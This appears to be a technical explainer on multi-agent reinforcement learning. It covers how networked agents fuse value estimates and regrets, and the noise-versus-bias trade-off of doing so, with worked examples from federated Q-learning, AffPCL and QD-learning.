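# Sharing value estimates and regrets among neighbouring agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

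## Values, regrets and neighbours: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time. They can learn separately or be linked by a communication network. In a network, each agent shares some of what it has learned with its neighbours, the agents next to it, and combines what it receives with what it already has. Most of the proposed uses are in sensor networks, power grids and groups of robots, where collecting all the data in one place is slow or costly.

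### Value estimates

At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its situation. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward one step away, γ² multiplies the reward two steps away, and so on. A value estimate is the agent's current guess of the total discounted reward that will follow from a state or from taking an action in a state. The first is written V(s), and the second is written Q(s, a) and called a Q-value.

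The agent does not have to wait for the whole future before it corrects a guess. The temporal-difference update, which Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out with its main variants, makes a correction after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and α is the step size, the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new observation that each update closes. Suppose a delivery robot values the corridor at 5. It rolls into the lobby, which it values at 10, and earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the estimate of the corridor's value from this step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. That is 5 above the old estimate, so with α = 0.1 the robot raises its value for the corridor by a tenth of the gap, to 5.5. Q-learning, the best-known variant, updates the value of each action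 in each state in the same way. It uses the value of the best action available in the next state, so it can learn about the best policy while the agent is still trying out worse ones.

A single step gives a noisy estimate of value, because the same action can lead to different outcomes. The true value averages over all possible outcomes, while each update uses only the one that occurred. If the step size is constant, old data also fade. At α = 0.1, an observation keeps about 12 per cent of its original weight after twenty further updates. This is useful when the environment changes, but when it doesn't, the estimate keeps fluctuating instead of settling.

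### Regret and correlated equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on what all the players do. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can learn from earlier rounds. Much of that learning uses regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned if it had played action j each time it actually played action i. Krishnamurthy, Gharehshiran and Hamdi (2014), in *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks*, give the example "every time you bought Windows, you should have bought Apple instead". Each pair of actions has its own regret, usually averaged over past rounds, so a player with five actions keeps a five-by-five table.

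They also describe a traffic game in which two drivers meet at a crossing and each either goes or waits. Suppose that each driver loses 10 in a crash, that a driver who goes while the other waits gains 2 and the waiting driver gets 0, and that both lose 1 if both wait. Over ten rounds, the first driver waits four times, and the second driver also waits each time. The first driver would have gained 2 by going instead of losing 1 in each of those four rounds, a difference of 12 in all, so the average regret for waiting instead of going is 1.2. If the second driver had gone in one of those four rounds, waiting would have avoided a crash, so the sum would be 3 × 3 − 10 = −1 and the average regret would be −0.1.

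What should players in such a game settle on? The familiar answer is a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. In the traffic game one Nash equilibrium has each driver going with probability 3/13, and each then loses about 0.77 a round on average. A traffic light does better. It shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. The driver on green knows that the other has red, so going pays 2 and waiting pays −1; the driver on red gets 0 by waiting and −10 by going. Neither gains by disobeying, and each earns 1 a round on average. This is a correlated equilibrium: a distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by departing from the action it is told to play. In symbols, a distribution p qualifies if, for every player and every pair of actions i and j,

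Σ p(i, others) × [ payoff(j, others) − payoff(i, others) ] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do.

The players don't need an actual light to reach a correlated equilibrium. If p is the observed frequency of each combination of actions, the left-hand side is the player's average regret for the pair (i, j). When no player has a positive regret, these frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. External regret, a weaker measure, compares a player's record with the best single action in hindsight. Driving it to zero guarantees only a looser kind of equilibrium.

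### Neighbours, weights and repeated averaging

The agents form a graph in which two agents are linked if they exchange information. An agent's neighbourhood is the set of agents linked to it. Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, distinguish the open neighbourhood, which excludes the agent itself, from the closed neighbourhood, which includes it. Fusion uses the closed neighbourhood, with each agent replacing its learned quantity with a weighted combination of its own and its neighbours' quantities. The weights form a weight matrix, whose entry for agents k and l is the weight k gives to what l sends. Entries for unlinked pairs of agents are zero, and each row sums to one.

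The simplest thing to do with such a matrix is to apply it over and over. The American statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this in 1974 as a model of how a group comes to share an opinion, and Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, describe it as the leading behavioural model of people who keep learning from the same neighbours. In every round each agent averages the beliefs that its neighbours held in the round before. Here are three agents on a line, A–B–C, who start with estimates of 9, 3 and 0 for the same quantity:

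| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first round, A computes 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3 = 7. C moves from 0 to 1, entirely because of B's estimate. A's original 9 affects C only in the second round, through B, because A and C have no link. Over further rounds, all three estimates converge to 4, the plain average of the starting estimates, because the columns of this matrix also sum to one. With other weights, a connected group will usually still agree, but on an average in which some agents count for more than others.

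Agents can agree on an inaccurate estimate. If the true value is 9, A started out exactly right, and two rounds of averaging moved its estimate to 6. The agents in DeGroot's model receive no new information after the start, but reinforcement learners keep collecting rewards between rounds, so their fusion always combines new evidence with older estimates.

### What fusion does for different groups

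The arithmetic is the same everywhere, but the benefit depends on what the agents have in common.

In some groups, every agent has its own copy of the same task, such as an identical simulator, and no agent's actions affect another's copy. Each agent could learn the right values alone, and sharing only speeds up learning by averaging out noise. In *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication*, Liu and Olshevsky (2023) had N agents run the temporal-difference update separately and average their results once, at the end. The part of the error bound that comes from random noise fell by a factor of N. With one of the step sizes they analysed, the part that comes from a poor starting guess did not fall at all, as one would expect, since averaging can't remove an error that all the copies share.

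Maity, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learning over a peer-to-peer network in *Variance-Reduced Q-Learning over Static and Time-Varying Networks*. They proved that with N agents and T samples per agent, the error shrinks like 1/√(NT), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√T for an agent on its own. Sixteen agents therefore cut the error bound to a quarter of a single agent's. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, that the samples each agent needs fall in proportion to the number of agents when a central server does the averaging and the goal is long-run average reward. Both results assume that an agent can sample every action in every state at will, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot at work.

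Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, also analysed agents that see only the states their own behaviour leads them to. They showed that the group can still learn if its members together cover all the states and actions, even when no single member does. So fusion among copies can also fill gaps, for example by giving an agent the value of a room that only others have entered.

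When teammates share one environment but have private rewards, sharing value estimates does something quite different from fusion. Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, describe a building whose temperature sensors all see the building's overall state and the actions of a remote controller, while each sensor observes only its own cost. The aim is to minimise the average cost across the building, which a sensor cannot learn from its own data alone. Suppose one action gives one agent a reward of 6 and another a reward of −8, while doing nothing gives both 0. The first agent correctly learns that the action is worth 6 to it. Averaging the two agents' estimates gives the action's value to the team, −1, which neither agent could have found alone.

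Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, extended this to agents that choose their own actions and send neighbours their estimates of the value function. The averaging step pulls every agent towards a common limit that depends on the team-average reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that if all agents receive the same reward, each can estimate the team value locally and the exchange is unnecessary. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on their scheme.

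When a team is searching for its best policy, the agents also have to exchange value estimates while they learn. If each agent first works out its own optimum, it assumes that future decisions will favour it, and the average of the agents' estimates is generally higher than any team policy could achieve.

Players in a game each pursue their own payoff, so they have no team value to assemble. They can still pool evidence about actions if the game is symmetric, meaning that swapping the players' identities does not change the payoffs. A player can then use a neighbour's regret for playing i instead of j to inform its own choice between i and j. Gharehshiran and colleagues base their groups on homophily, the tendency of agents to be linked with similar agents. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the example of sensors tracking one target, where a sensor can save its battery by sleeping while its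 neighbours are awake.

I would be wrong to treat these regrets as repeated measurements of one thing, though.

Two players in the same round face different opponents, because each player is one of the other's opponents. In the traffic game, if one driver goes and the other waits, the first learns about going and the second learns about waiting.

Cheruiyot and colleagues divide the field differently, into learning through a central coordinator, learning over a peer-to-peer network, and learning among players with conflicting interests. This scheme is useful for finding algorithms but less useful for deciding whether to connect a group of agents, because separate copies of one task occur both with and without a central server, and fusion serves the same purpose in either case.

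### What travels along the links

Value estimates and regrets summarise an agent's experience. In the algorithms that Woo and colleagues analyse, agents share their Q-values but not the underlying data. Agents could instead send every state, action and reward for the receiver to learn from, or they could send only rewards. In *Distributed scalable coupled policy algorithm for networked multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), each agent uses reward signals from agents a few links away to estimate an average Q-value for its neighbourhood. Kar and colleagues considered having every agent forward every cost to a central computer, but judged that limited energy and bandwidth could rule this out. Players in a game can also tell each other which actions they took. They do this in all three algorithms that Krishnamurthy and colleagues present, but only the third also fuses regrets.

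Messages that agents use while acting are a separate category. In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026), each drone's planner takes in information about its neighbours relative to itself and outputs a target position. "Consensus" here refers to the drones' positions, not to agreement on value estimates. The categories can overlap in one system. Zhang and colleagues' agents share value estimates but also observe the full state and everyone's actions, so comparing them with agents that see less would not isolate the effect of sharing.

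### Learning alone

The natural baseline for these methods is the independent learner, an agent that learns only from its own experience and treats other agents as part of its environment. If each agent has its own copy of the task, learning independently is only slower than sharing, but in a shared environment it is harder because the other agents are learning too.

The traffic game shows why. If the second driver goes in one round out of ten, going is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 on average to the first driver. If the second driver learns to go in three rounds out of ten, going is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6. The first driver's estimate is now badly wrong, although neither the crossing nor the first driver's behaviour has changed. Once the first driver adjusts, the second driver's estimates go out of date too. Researchers call this non-stationarity or the "moving target problem",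 a phrase that *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) repeats. Non-stationarity undermines the usual convergence proofs, which assume that an action in a given state always has the same distribution of consequences.

*Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) reports a small demonstration with agents that choose where to forward data packets. An agent at one node learned faster and performed better when it learned alone than when a second node was also learning. How much this matters in general is less clear. According to the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), independent learners may fail to converge except in some special settings, yet they often do acceptably in practice. Exchanging value estimates does not by itself remove the difficulty, since the neighbours keep changing their policies.

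The label "independent" also needs checking before anyone relies on a comparison. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) defines independent learners in the usual way, but its experiments train a single neural network on all the agents' combined experience. Agents trained this way already share a great deal, so a fusion method that only matches them may still perform much better than agents that learn alone.

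## Deciding whether to share: less noise against added bias

A value estimate is noisy if it rests on few random observations, and biased if it is pulled towards numbers that describe something else. Fusion reduces the noise but adds bias whenever the neighbours' true values differ from the agent's own. Whether to connect a group of learners depends on which effect is larger, which can change as they learn.

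### Two agents and one weight

Suppose two agents each estimate the value of a state. Their estimates are independent and right on average, and each has variance v, the expected squared distance from the true value. The two true values differ by d. If an agent gives its neighbour's estimate weight w and its own 1 − w, its expected squared error is

[(1 − w)² + w²] v + w² d²

The first part is noise, which is lowest at equal weights, where it is v/2. The second part is bias, because the agent has moved a fraction w of the way towards its neighbour's true value. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

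w = v / (2v + d²)

The best weight w is one half when d = 0, and it falls towards zero as the gap grows or the noise shrinks. The error at this weight is (1 − w)v, which is always below v, so sharing would never increase the error of an agent that could set w perfectly. In practice the agent doesn't know d, and many schemes fix w in advance.

Here is what a fixed weight does when the variance after t observations is 1/t and d is 0.2:

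| Observations per agent | Error alone | Error with equal weights | Best weight on neighbour | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.42 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.10 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0105 | 0.02 | 0.00098 |

Equal averaging has clearly lower error than learning alone at ten observations, the same error at 50, and about ten times the error by 1,000. Its error can never fall below 0.01 because the average converges to the midpoint between the two values. A fixed weight w helps while t < 2(1 − w)/(w d²), so a smaller weight helps for longer, and a weight of 0.1 would help until t = 450. Doubling d cuts the useful period to a quarter. A short trial can therefore favour a sharing scheme that will do harm over the life of the system.

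Agents can measure d only roughly by comparing their estimates, because the difference between two noisy estimates has variance 2v. At t = 50 the standard deviation of this difference is 0.2, as large as d itself, so the agents can't reliably tell whether they have passed the break-even point. Any rule for selecting similar neighbours has the same problem.

If agents use a constant step size α, their estimates never stop being noisy. When each observation has variance 1, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α). For α = 0.1 this is about 0.053, which is above the break-even level of 0.02, so equal averaging with a neighbour at d = 0.2 keeps helping indefinitely. For α = 0.02 it is about 0.010, and equal averaging eventually hurts. Agents that take large steps to keep up with a changing environment therefore gain more from sharing than agents that take small steps and average over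 a long record.

The formula applies to one exchange of independent estimates. When agents average repeatedly, their estimates soon share errors, so later rounds remove less noise. Bias also spreads between states, because a temporal-difference update uses the estimate for the next state. If every update has a bias of 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the bias in the estimates can build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

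### One answer for several environments

Most of the theory on differing agents comes from federated reinforcement learning, where agents keep their raw experience to themselves and a central server averages what they have learned. In an early paper, *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied agents that have the same states, actions and rewards but whose actions have different consequences, such as drones flying in different winds. In their algorithm, QAvg, each agent updates its table of Q-values a few times, the server averages the tables, and each agent continues from the average.

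They proved that the average converges to the best Q-values of an "imaginary environment", whose transition probabilities are the average of the real ones. If a gust pushes one drone off course 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, both end up with a table for a drone that goes off course half the time. For any policy, the value in the imaginary environment differs from the average value across the real ones by at most γκ/(1 − γ)², where κ measures how far the environments are from their average. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, κ is multiplied by 90. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why small differences between environments can matter to far-sighted agents.

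To test this, Jin and colleagues mixed a common set of transition probabilities with random ones specific to each agent, then raised the random share from 0 to 0.8. In randomly generated tasks, the average return (the total discounted reward) fell from 35.42 to 33.29, about 6 per cent. In a task of walking along a windy cliff, it barely fell, from 133.97 to 133.65. QAvg, as they define it, uses the exact transition probabilities, so averaging has no sampling noise to remove and the fall reflects bias alone. However, they scored the shared policy in the common environment, so the figures don't measure how much return an agent would lose in its own.

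Later work has strengthened the guarantees but not removed the gap. In *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026) studied agents that average their policy parameters. They proved that the group comes close to the best common policy, within a gap that depends on how much the environments differ. They also showed that the best common policy may have to act at random or change over time, which a single learner in a fixed environment never needs.

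A small example shows how that can happen. Two robots in different buildings must each leave a room. The door is on the left in one building and on the right in the other, and neither robot can tell which building it is in. Getting out earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always trying the left earns 1 in one building and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. Choosing a side by coin toss at each step averages 0.91, and trying left first and then right averages 0.95. If each robot learned alone, it would learn where its own door is.

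Whether the gap counts as bias depends on the agents' objective. *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Heath and Mitra, 2024) studies agents that have different rewards in otherwise identical environments and seek the policy with the best average reward. Agents that learn on their own between exchanges drift towards their own optima. To prevent this, each agent stores the group's direction of improvement from the last exchange and adds only the change in its own direction since then. Under a technical condition on the shape of the problem, the paper proves convergence to the group's best policy with no leftover bias and an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of agents. In the two-agent example, this is like making the midpoint the target, so averaging halves the variance without adding bias. If an agent's target is its own value instead,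 the correction moves it away from that target.

### Correcting towards each agent's own answer

Zhang and Azizan (2025), in *Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction*, set out to keep the noise reduction while letting every agent converge to its own solution. Their method, AffPCL, uses a central server. Each agent i keeps a private estimate x_i, and all of them also maintain a shared estimate x̄. With the corrections written so that they are added, as in the temporal-difference update, the rule is

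x_i ← x_i + α [ own(x_i) + group(x̄) − reference(x̄) ]

The own term is the ordinary correction from the agent's latest observation. In temporal-difference learning it is r + γV(s′) − V(s), computed with the agent's private values. It points in the right direction on average but is noisy. The group term is the average of all n agents' corrections to the shared estimate. It has far less noise but moves the estimate toward the group's solution. The reference term corrects for this. It is the correction to the shared estimate that agent i's observation would imply if the reward were the group's average reward. The group and reference terms cancel on average, leaving only the agent's own target.

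The noise falls because the own and reference terms use the same observation. Suppose robots in separate buildings each estimate their average reward per trip, which depends on how crowded the building is. The group's average is 1, and one robot always earns 0.2 more than the group would in the same conditions, so its true value is 1.2. On an unusually quiet day it earns 3.2. Alone, it would use 3.2 as its observation, which is 2 too high. Under AffPCL, it subtracts the 3 that the group would earn on average in such conditions and adds the mean of what all the robots earned that day, say 1.05. The result is 1.25, because the subtraction removes the effect of the quiet day but keeps the robot's 0.2 advantage.

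This cancellation removes randomness in which states an agent visits. In Zhang and Azizan's model, the transition fully determines the reward, so rewards have no other source of randomness. If rewards also had randomness private to each agent, subtracting the group's average reward would not remove it.

The agents don't start out knowing the group's average reward function, so they estimate it jointly while they learn. If they also visit states with different frequencies, the server multiplies each observation in the group term by a density ratio, which is how often agent i visits that state divided by how often the group does. A state that agent i never visits then has no influence on its group term. The ratio can't exceed n, because agent i is part of the group average, and this limits how much the adjustment can amplify the noise.

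Zhang and Azizan proved that each agent's mean squared error after t observations is, up to constants and logarithms, (1/t) × max(1/n, δ), where n is the number of agents and δ runs from 0 for identical agents to 1 for very different ones. With twenty agents and δ = 0.05, each agent needs about a twentieth of the data it would need alone. With δ = 0.3, each needs about 30 per cent, and adding more agents does not improve the bound. At δ = 1, the rate is the same as for an agent learning alone.

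AffPCL's benefit doesn't fade with time, whereas in the two-agent table the best weight on the neighbour shrinks towards zero. Fusing finished estimates can reduce noise only by adding bias. AffPCL compares rewards observation by observation, so it can keep using the similarity between agents to remove noise from every new sample.

Several conditions stand between this result and a working system:

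- The δ in the bound is an effective figure: the raw difference multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem, and capped at 1. For temporal-difference learning with linear features, Zhang and Azizan bound the factor by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9. In the worst case that the bound allows, a raw difference of 5 per cent would leave almost no guaranteed saving.
- Someone has to supply the density ratios. Zhang and Azizan proved that similarity between environments does not in general make the ratios proportionately easier to estimate, so the full theorem assumes either known ratios or an estimator that exploits extra structure.
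- The agents communicate after every observation and send the server the states they sampled. Each round takes up to four times the communication of plain averaging and six times the computation.
- The theorem is about a server that hears from everyone. It gives no guarantee for agents that hear only from neighbours on a network.

"Never worse than learning alone" also describes rates, so hidden constants could still make sharing worse over a short run. In the paper's reinforcement learning test, ten agents using SARSA, a temporal-difference method that learns Q-values for the policy in use, had lower error with AffPCL than with either independent learning or plain averaging. The agents estimated the density ratios from simple visit counts, which is encouraging. But the discount factor was only 0.1, which makes the multiplier above about 1.2, so the test provides little evidence about far-sighted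 agents.

Whether an agent should be connected to the group depends on its distance from the group's average, which may be small even if every individual neighbour is far away. If three agents have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the middle agent is one unit from each of the others, but its value equals the average of all three. In a simulation with large differences between agents, Zhang and Azizan found that a typical agent did about as well as it would have alone, while the agent nearest the average still learned much faster. A rule that connected only similar agents would have left that agent without neighbours.

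### Sharing the part that agents have in common

Another approach is to average only some of what each agent learns. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation*, apply it to agents that follow one policy under one reward function in different environments, such as robot vacuum cleaners in different homes. The goal is long-run average reward, so a state's value is the total reward that follows it in excess of that average. Each agent's value function has the form

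V_k(s) = φ(s)ᵀ B ω_k

where φ(s) is a known list of d numbers describing the state, B is a matrix with d rows and r columns that all the agents share, and ω_k is a private list of r numbers. The columns of B are patterns that recur across the environments, and ω_k records how strongly each pattern applies to agent k. With 100 features and 20 agents, learning separately means fitting 2,000 numbers. If three patterns suffice, the group fits 300 shared numbers and 60 private ones.

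In each round, every agent takes L steps in its own environment and compares the rewards it received with what its estimates predicted. It uses the error to adjust ω_k, its estimate of its own average reward, and its copy of B. It changes B only in directions that the current patterns don't already cover. The server averages the copies of B, makes the columns perpendicular and unit length again, and sends the result back. The server does not average the private numbers, so agents can give the same pattern different weights without biasing one another's estimates.

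The main assumption is that the true value functions fit this form with exactly r patterns. The designer also has to choose r beforehand. Wang and colleagues also assume that the features are bounded, that the policy explores enough to determine the values, and that each environment settles quickly into a steady distribution of visits. Their fourth numbered assumption is that the agents together cover all r patterns well. If 19 agents depend on one pattern and the twentieth on a different one, the twentieth has no other agent to learn its pattern with, and the guarantee for the group weakens.

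Under these conditions, and with enough agents and rounds, they proved that the combined squared error shrinks like 1/√(TLK) for T rounds and K agents, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of agents therefore lowers the bound as much as doubling the number of rounds. The bound doesn't show how much the group gains by fitting 360 numbers instead of 2,000, because assuming bounded features hides the dependence on d.

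Wang and colleagues judged the environments in some previous experiments, including those of Jin and colleagues, too similar to be a demanding test, because one policy could do well in all of them. They therefore reversed the controls for half of the agents in a pole-balancing task and a swinging-arm task, so that a good action for one half was a bad one for the other. The agents shared the lower layers of their neural networks and kept the final layers private. Most agents ended with more reward than under separate learning or full averaging. The tests used six agents and three random seeds, so they are evidence that partial sharing can still help when agents' tasks conflict severely, but they do not show how often it will.

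### One task, different coverage

So far the agents have differed in what they are trying to learn, but agents can also have the same task and differ only in which parts of it they have seen. Their true Q-values are then identical, so d is zero. Their Q-tables may still look very different, because one agent has thousands of observations where the other has only its starting guess.

The two-agent formula extends to this case. If the agent's own estimate has variance v₁ and its neighbour's has v₂, the best weight on the neighbour is

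w = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + d²)

Suppose d is still 0.2 and each variance is 1 divided by the number of visits. In a state that the agent has visited twice and its neighbour 200 times, the best weight on the neighbour's value is 0.92. If the counts are reversed, it is 0.01. A single weight for the whole table would therefore be far from the best one in at least one of these states. For a state that the agent has never visited, the neighbour's value is usually the better guess even if the tasks differ somewhat.

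Woo and colleagues, who showed that a group needs only joint coverage, also bounded the number of samples each agent needs when estimates are averaged with equal weights. The bound contains a factor for uneven coverage, which is 1 when all agents visit each state-action pair equally often and can rise as high as the number of agents. In large enough problems, it reaches that maximum when only one agent ever visits some state-action pair, which cancels the whole speedup from having more agents.

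The remedy is to weight each entry of the table by experience. An agent's entry for a state–action pair gets a weight proportional to (1 − α)^(−N), where N is the number of times the agent has visited that pair since the last exchange. With α = 0.05, an agent with 25 visits gets a weight of 3.6, against 1 for an agent with none. If only one agent in a group of 20 has visited the pair, those 25 visits raise its share of the average from 5 per cent to about 16 per cent. This weighting removes the uneven-coverage factor from the bound, and the group needs about as much data as one learner with access to everybody's experience. However, agents must send visit counts along with their Q-values, which doubles the communication.

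Woo and colleagues tested an extreme case. The task had two states and 20 actions, and each of the 20 agents always took a different action from the others, so each saw only two of the 40 entries in the table. Both weighting schemes reached the right Q-values, but equal averaging was much slower, because for each entry 19 agents kept returning the old value. The two schemes performed almost equally well when the agents exchanged tables after every step. Equal averaging got worse as exchanges became rarer, while experience weighting did best with an exchange every 10 to 50 steps and got worse at longer intervals.

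These weights are safe only because all the agents face the same task. Visit counts measure how much data an agent has from its own environment, so if the environments differ, the most experienced agent gets the most weight and can pull the others towards estimates that are wrong for them. Comparing entries that two agents have both visited often can help detect this, because those entries should agree to within the noise if the tasks match.

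The kind of value the agents estimate also matters. In Q-learning, agents that share a task have the same target, however they explore. But agents that use temporal-difference learning to evaluate their own policies have different true values whenever they behave differently, even in identical environments. An apparent difference in coverage between these agents is partly a difference in target, so d is not zero.

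## Sharing value estimates, step by step

If an agent's goal is to maximise only its own reward, a pull towards its neighbours' value estimates introduces bias. In a team with private rewards and a shared goal, such as the building's temperature sensors, the pull passes information about each member's rewards to the others. Kar and colleagues' method is the simplest case because a remote controller chooses the actions and the agents only have to learn what those actions are worth.

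### QD-learning: a pull and a correction

In QD-learning, every agent keeps its own table of Q-values. When the controller takes action a in state s, each agent n updates its entry for that pair and leaves the rest of the table alone. Kar and colleagues' rule uses costs and minimises them. Written for rewards, it is

Q_n(s, a) ← Q_n(s, a) + β Σ [ Q_l(s, a) − Q_n(s, a) ] + α [ r_n + γ max_b Q_n(s′, b) − Q_n(s, a) ]

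The sum runs over the neighbours l that agent n can reach at that moment. The last bracket is ordinary Q-learning with the agent's own reward. The middle term moves the agent's entry towards each neighbour's entry by a fraction β of the gap. The agent computes both terms from its old estimate, so this is a consensus strategy. Only one entry changes at a time, so a message needs only one number.

Suppose two linked agents have only one available action, which ends the task. It gives the first agent a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 10, so the team's average reward is 5. Both estimates start at 0, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.3. After the first trial, the second agent's estimate is 2 and the first agent's is still 0. On the second trial, the first agent's estimate rises to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, although it has never received a reward. The second agent's estimate rises to 2 − 0.6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3. The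 average of the two estimates rises from 1 to 1.8 and approaches 5 over further trials.

The individual estimates don't reach 5 if α and β stay fixed. Each agent's own reward keeps pulling its estimate away from the other's, and the gap settles at 10/(1 + 2β/α). With these step sizes, the agents end at 3.75 and 6.25. Only the ratio of β to α matters for where they end:

| β/α | Agent with reward 0 | Agent with reward 10 |
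|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sharing) | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 10 | 4.76 | 5.24 |
| 100 | 4.98 | 5.02 |

To bring every agent to the team value, the ratio has to grow without limit. Kar and colleagues therefore let both step sizes shrink, but at different speeds:

α = a/(k + 1)^τ₁ and β = b/(k + 1)^τ₂, with τ₂ smaller than τ₁,

where k counts the earlier visits to the state–action pair, and a and b are positive constants. With τ₁ = 1, τ₂ = 0.2 and a = b, the ratio is about 40 by the hundredth visit, and the gap in the example is down to roughly 0.12.

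Both step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite, or the estimates could stall before they recover from a bad starting guess. The squares of α must have a finite sum so that the noise in the rewards dies out, which requires τ₁ above 1/2. τ₂ must be smaller than τ₁ by more than 1/(2 + ε), where ε is a positive number for which the average of |reward|^(2+ε) is finite. For bounded rewards, ε can be arbitrarily large, so any τ₂ below τ₁ works, but rewards with frequent extreme values need a wider gap between the exponents.

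### When 5 is the wrong number

Both agents now value the action at 5. Suppose the alternative is to do nothing, which gives each agent 3. A controller that serves the team should take the action, because 5 is more than 3.

If the first agent chose for itself and cared only about its own reward, the same estimate would mislead it. It would take the action expecting 5 and get 0, when it could have had 3. More data would not help, because the method converges to 5. An independent learner would have learned the correct value, 0, without any messages.

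So choosing to fuse value estimates also means choosing an objective. An agent that needs both the team's estimates and its own can keep a second table that it never fuses, though this uses some extra memory. Comparing the two tables would also show where the team's interest differs from the agent's.

### What QD-learning guarantees

Kar and colleagues proved that every agent's table converges with probability 1 to the same limit, and that the best entry for each state in the limiting table is the optimal team value. The controller could then get the best action from any agent.

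The argument starts from the team's average table. Links run both ways and all agents use the same β, so whatever the pull adds to one agent's estimate, it subtracts from its neighbour's. The pull therefore leaves the average unchanged, and only rewards and estimates of the next state change it. The average would follow ordinary Q-learning on the team's average reward exactly if the update did not take a maximum over next actions. Suppose one agent values two next actions at 10 and 0, and the other values them at 0 and 10. Each expects 10 from the next state, but the average table gives 5 for either action. This error disappears only as the agents come to agree, so they must reach agreement faster than they learn.

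The network itself can be poor. Links may fail at random, and the network may even be disconnected at every single moment, provided that it is connected on average and that failures at different times are independent. A scheme in which one random pair of neighbours talks at a time qualifies. The demands on observation are heavier:

- Every agent sees the full state and the controller's action without error.
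- Every action recurs in every state, without end.
- Messages arrive exactly as sent, with no noise or rounding.

The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. The only evidence on speed is a small simulation with 40 agents on a ring, two states, two actions and links that failed half the time. The agents' average costs for each state–action pair ranged from 0 to 400, so a typical agent's own cost differed from the team's by about 100. Even so, a randomly chosen agent stayed reasonably close to centralised Q-learning, which used all 40 costs. Kar and colleagues expect the same in larger problems because the growing ratio lets each agent follow the team's average reward almost immediately, but a single run with four table entries is weak support for that.

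### Agents that choose their own actions

QD-learning becomes impractical when the agents choose their own actions, because the table needs an entry for every combination of those actions in every state. With 20 agents, two actions each and 20 states, that is about 21 million entries, and the team would have to visit each one many times.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the table with a formula and split the learning in two. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates values and the actor is the policy, which the agent adjusts in the direction that the critic favours. Agent i's critic has parameters ω_i, and its policy π_i has parameters θ_i. The goal is the highest long-run average reward, so Q measures how much future team reward exceeds that average. At each step, agent i does the following:

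1. It receives its own reward r_i and updates μ_i, a running average of its own rewards.
2. It sees the next state s′, chooses its next action, and observes the next joint action a′, which lists every agent's choice.
3. It computes the error δ_i = r_i − μ_i + Q(s′, a′; ω_i) − Q(s, a; ω_i).
4. It corrects its critic with a step size α: ω̃_i = ω_i + α δ_i ∇Q(s, a; ω_i), where ∇Q shows how the estimate responds to each parameter.
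5. It adjusts its policy with a step size η: θ_i ← θ_i + η A_i ∇log π_i(a_i | s).
6. It sends ω̃_i to its neighbours and replaces its critic with a weighted average: ω_i ← Σ c(i, j) ω̃_j.

This is a diffusion strategy because each agent learns first and averages afterwards. The weights c(i, j) form the weight matrix, whose columns must also sum to one on average so that no agent's reward counts for more than another's.

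A_i in the fifth step is the advantage of agent i's action. It equals the estimated team value of the actions taken, minus the average estimate over all the actions agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions unchanged. Suppose an agent picks between two actions with equal probability and, given what the others did, the critic's estimates for them are 5 and 1. The average is 3, so the first action has an advantage of +2 and the second −2. The agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat the first action after taking it, and less likely to repeat the second.

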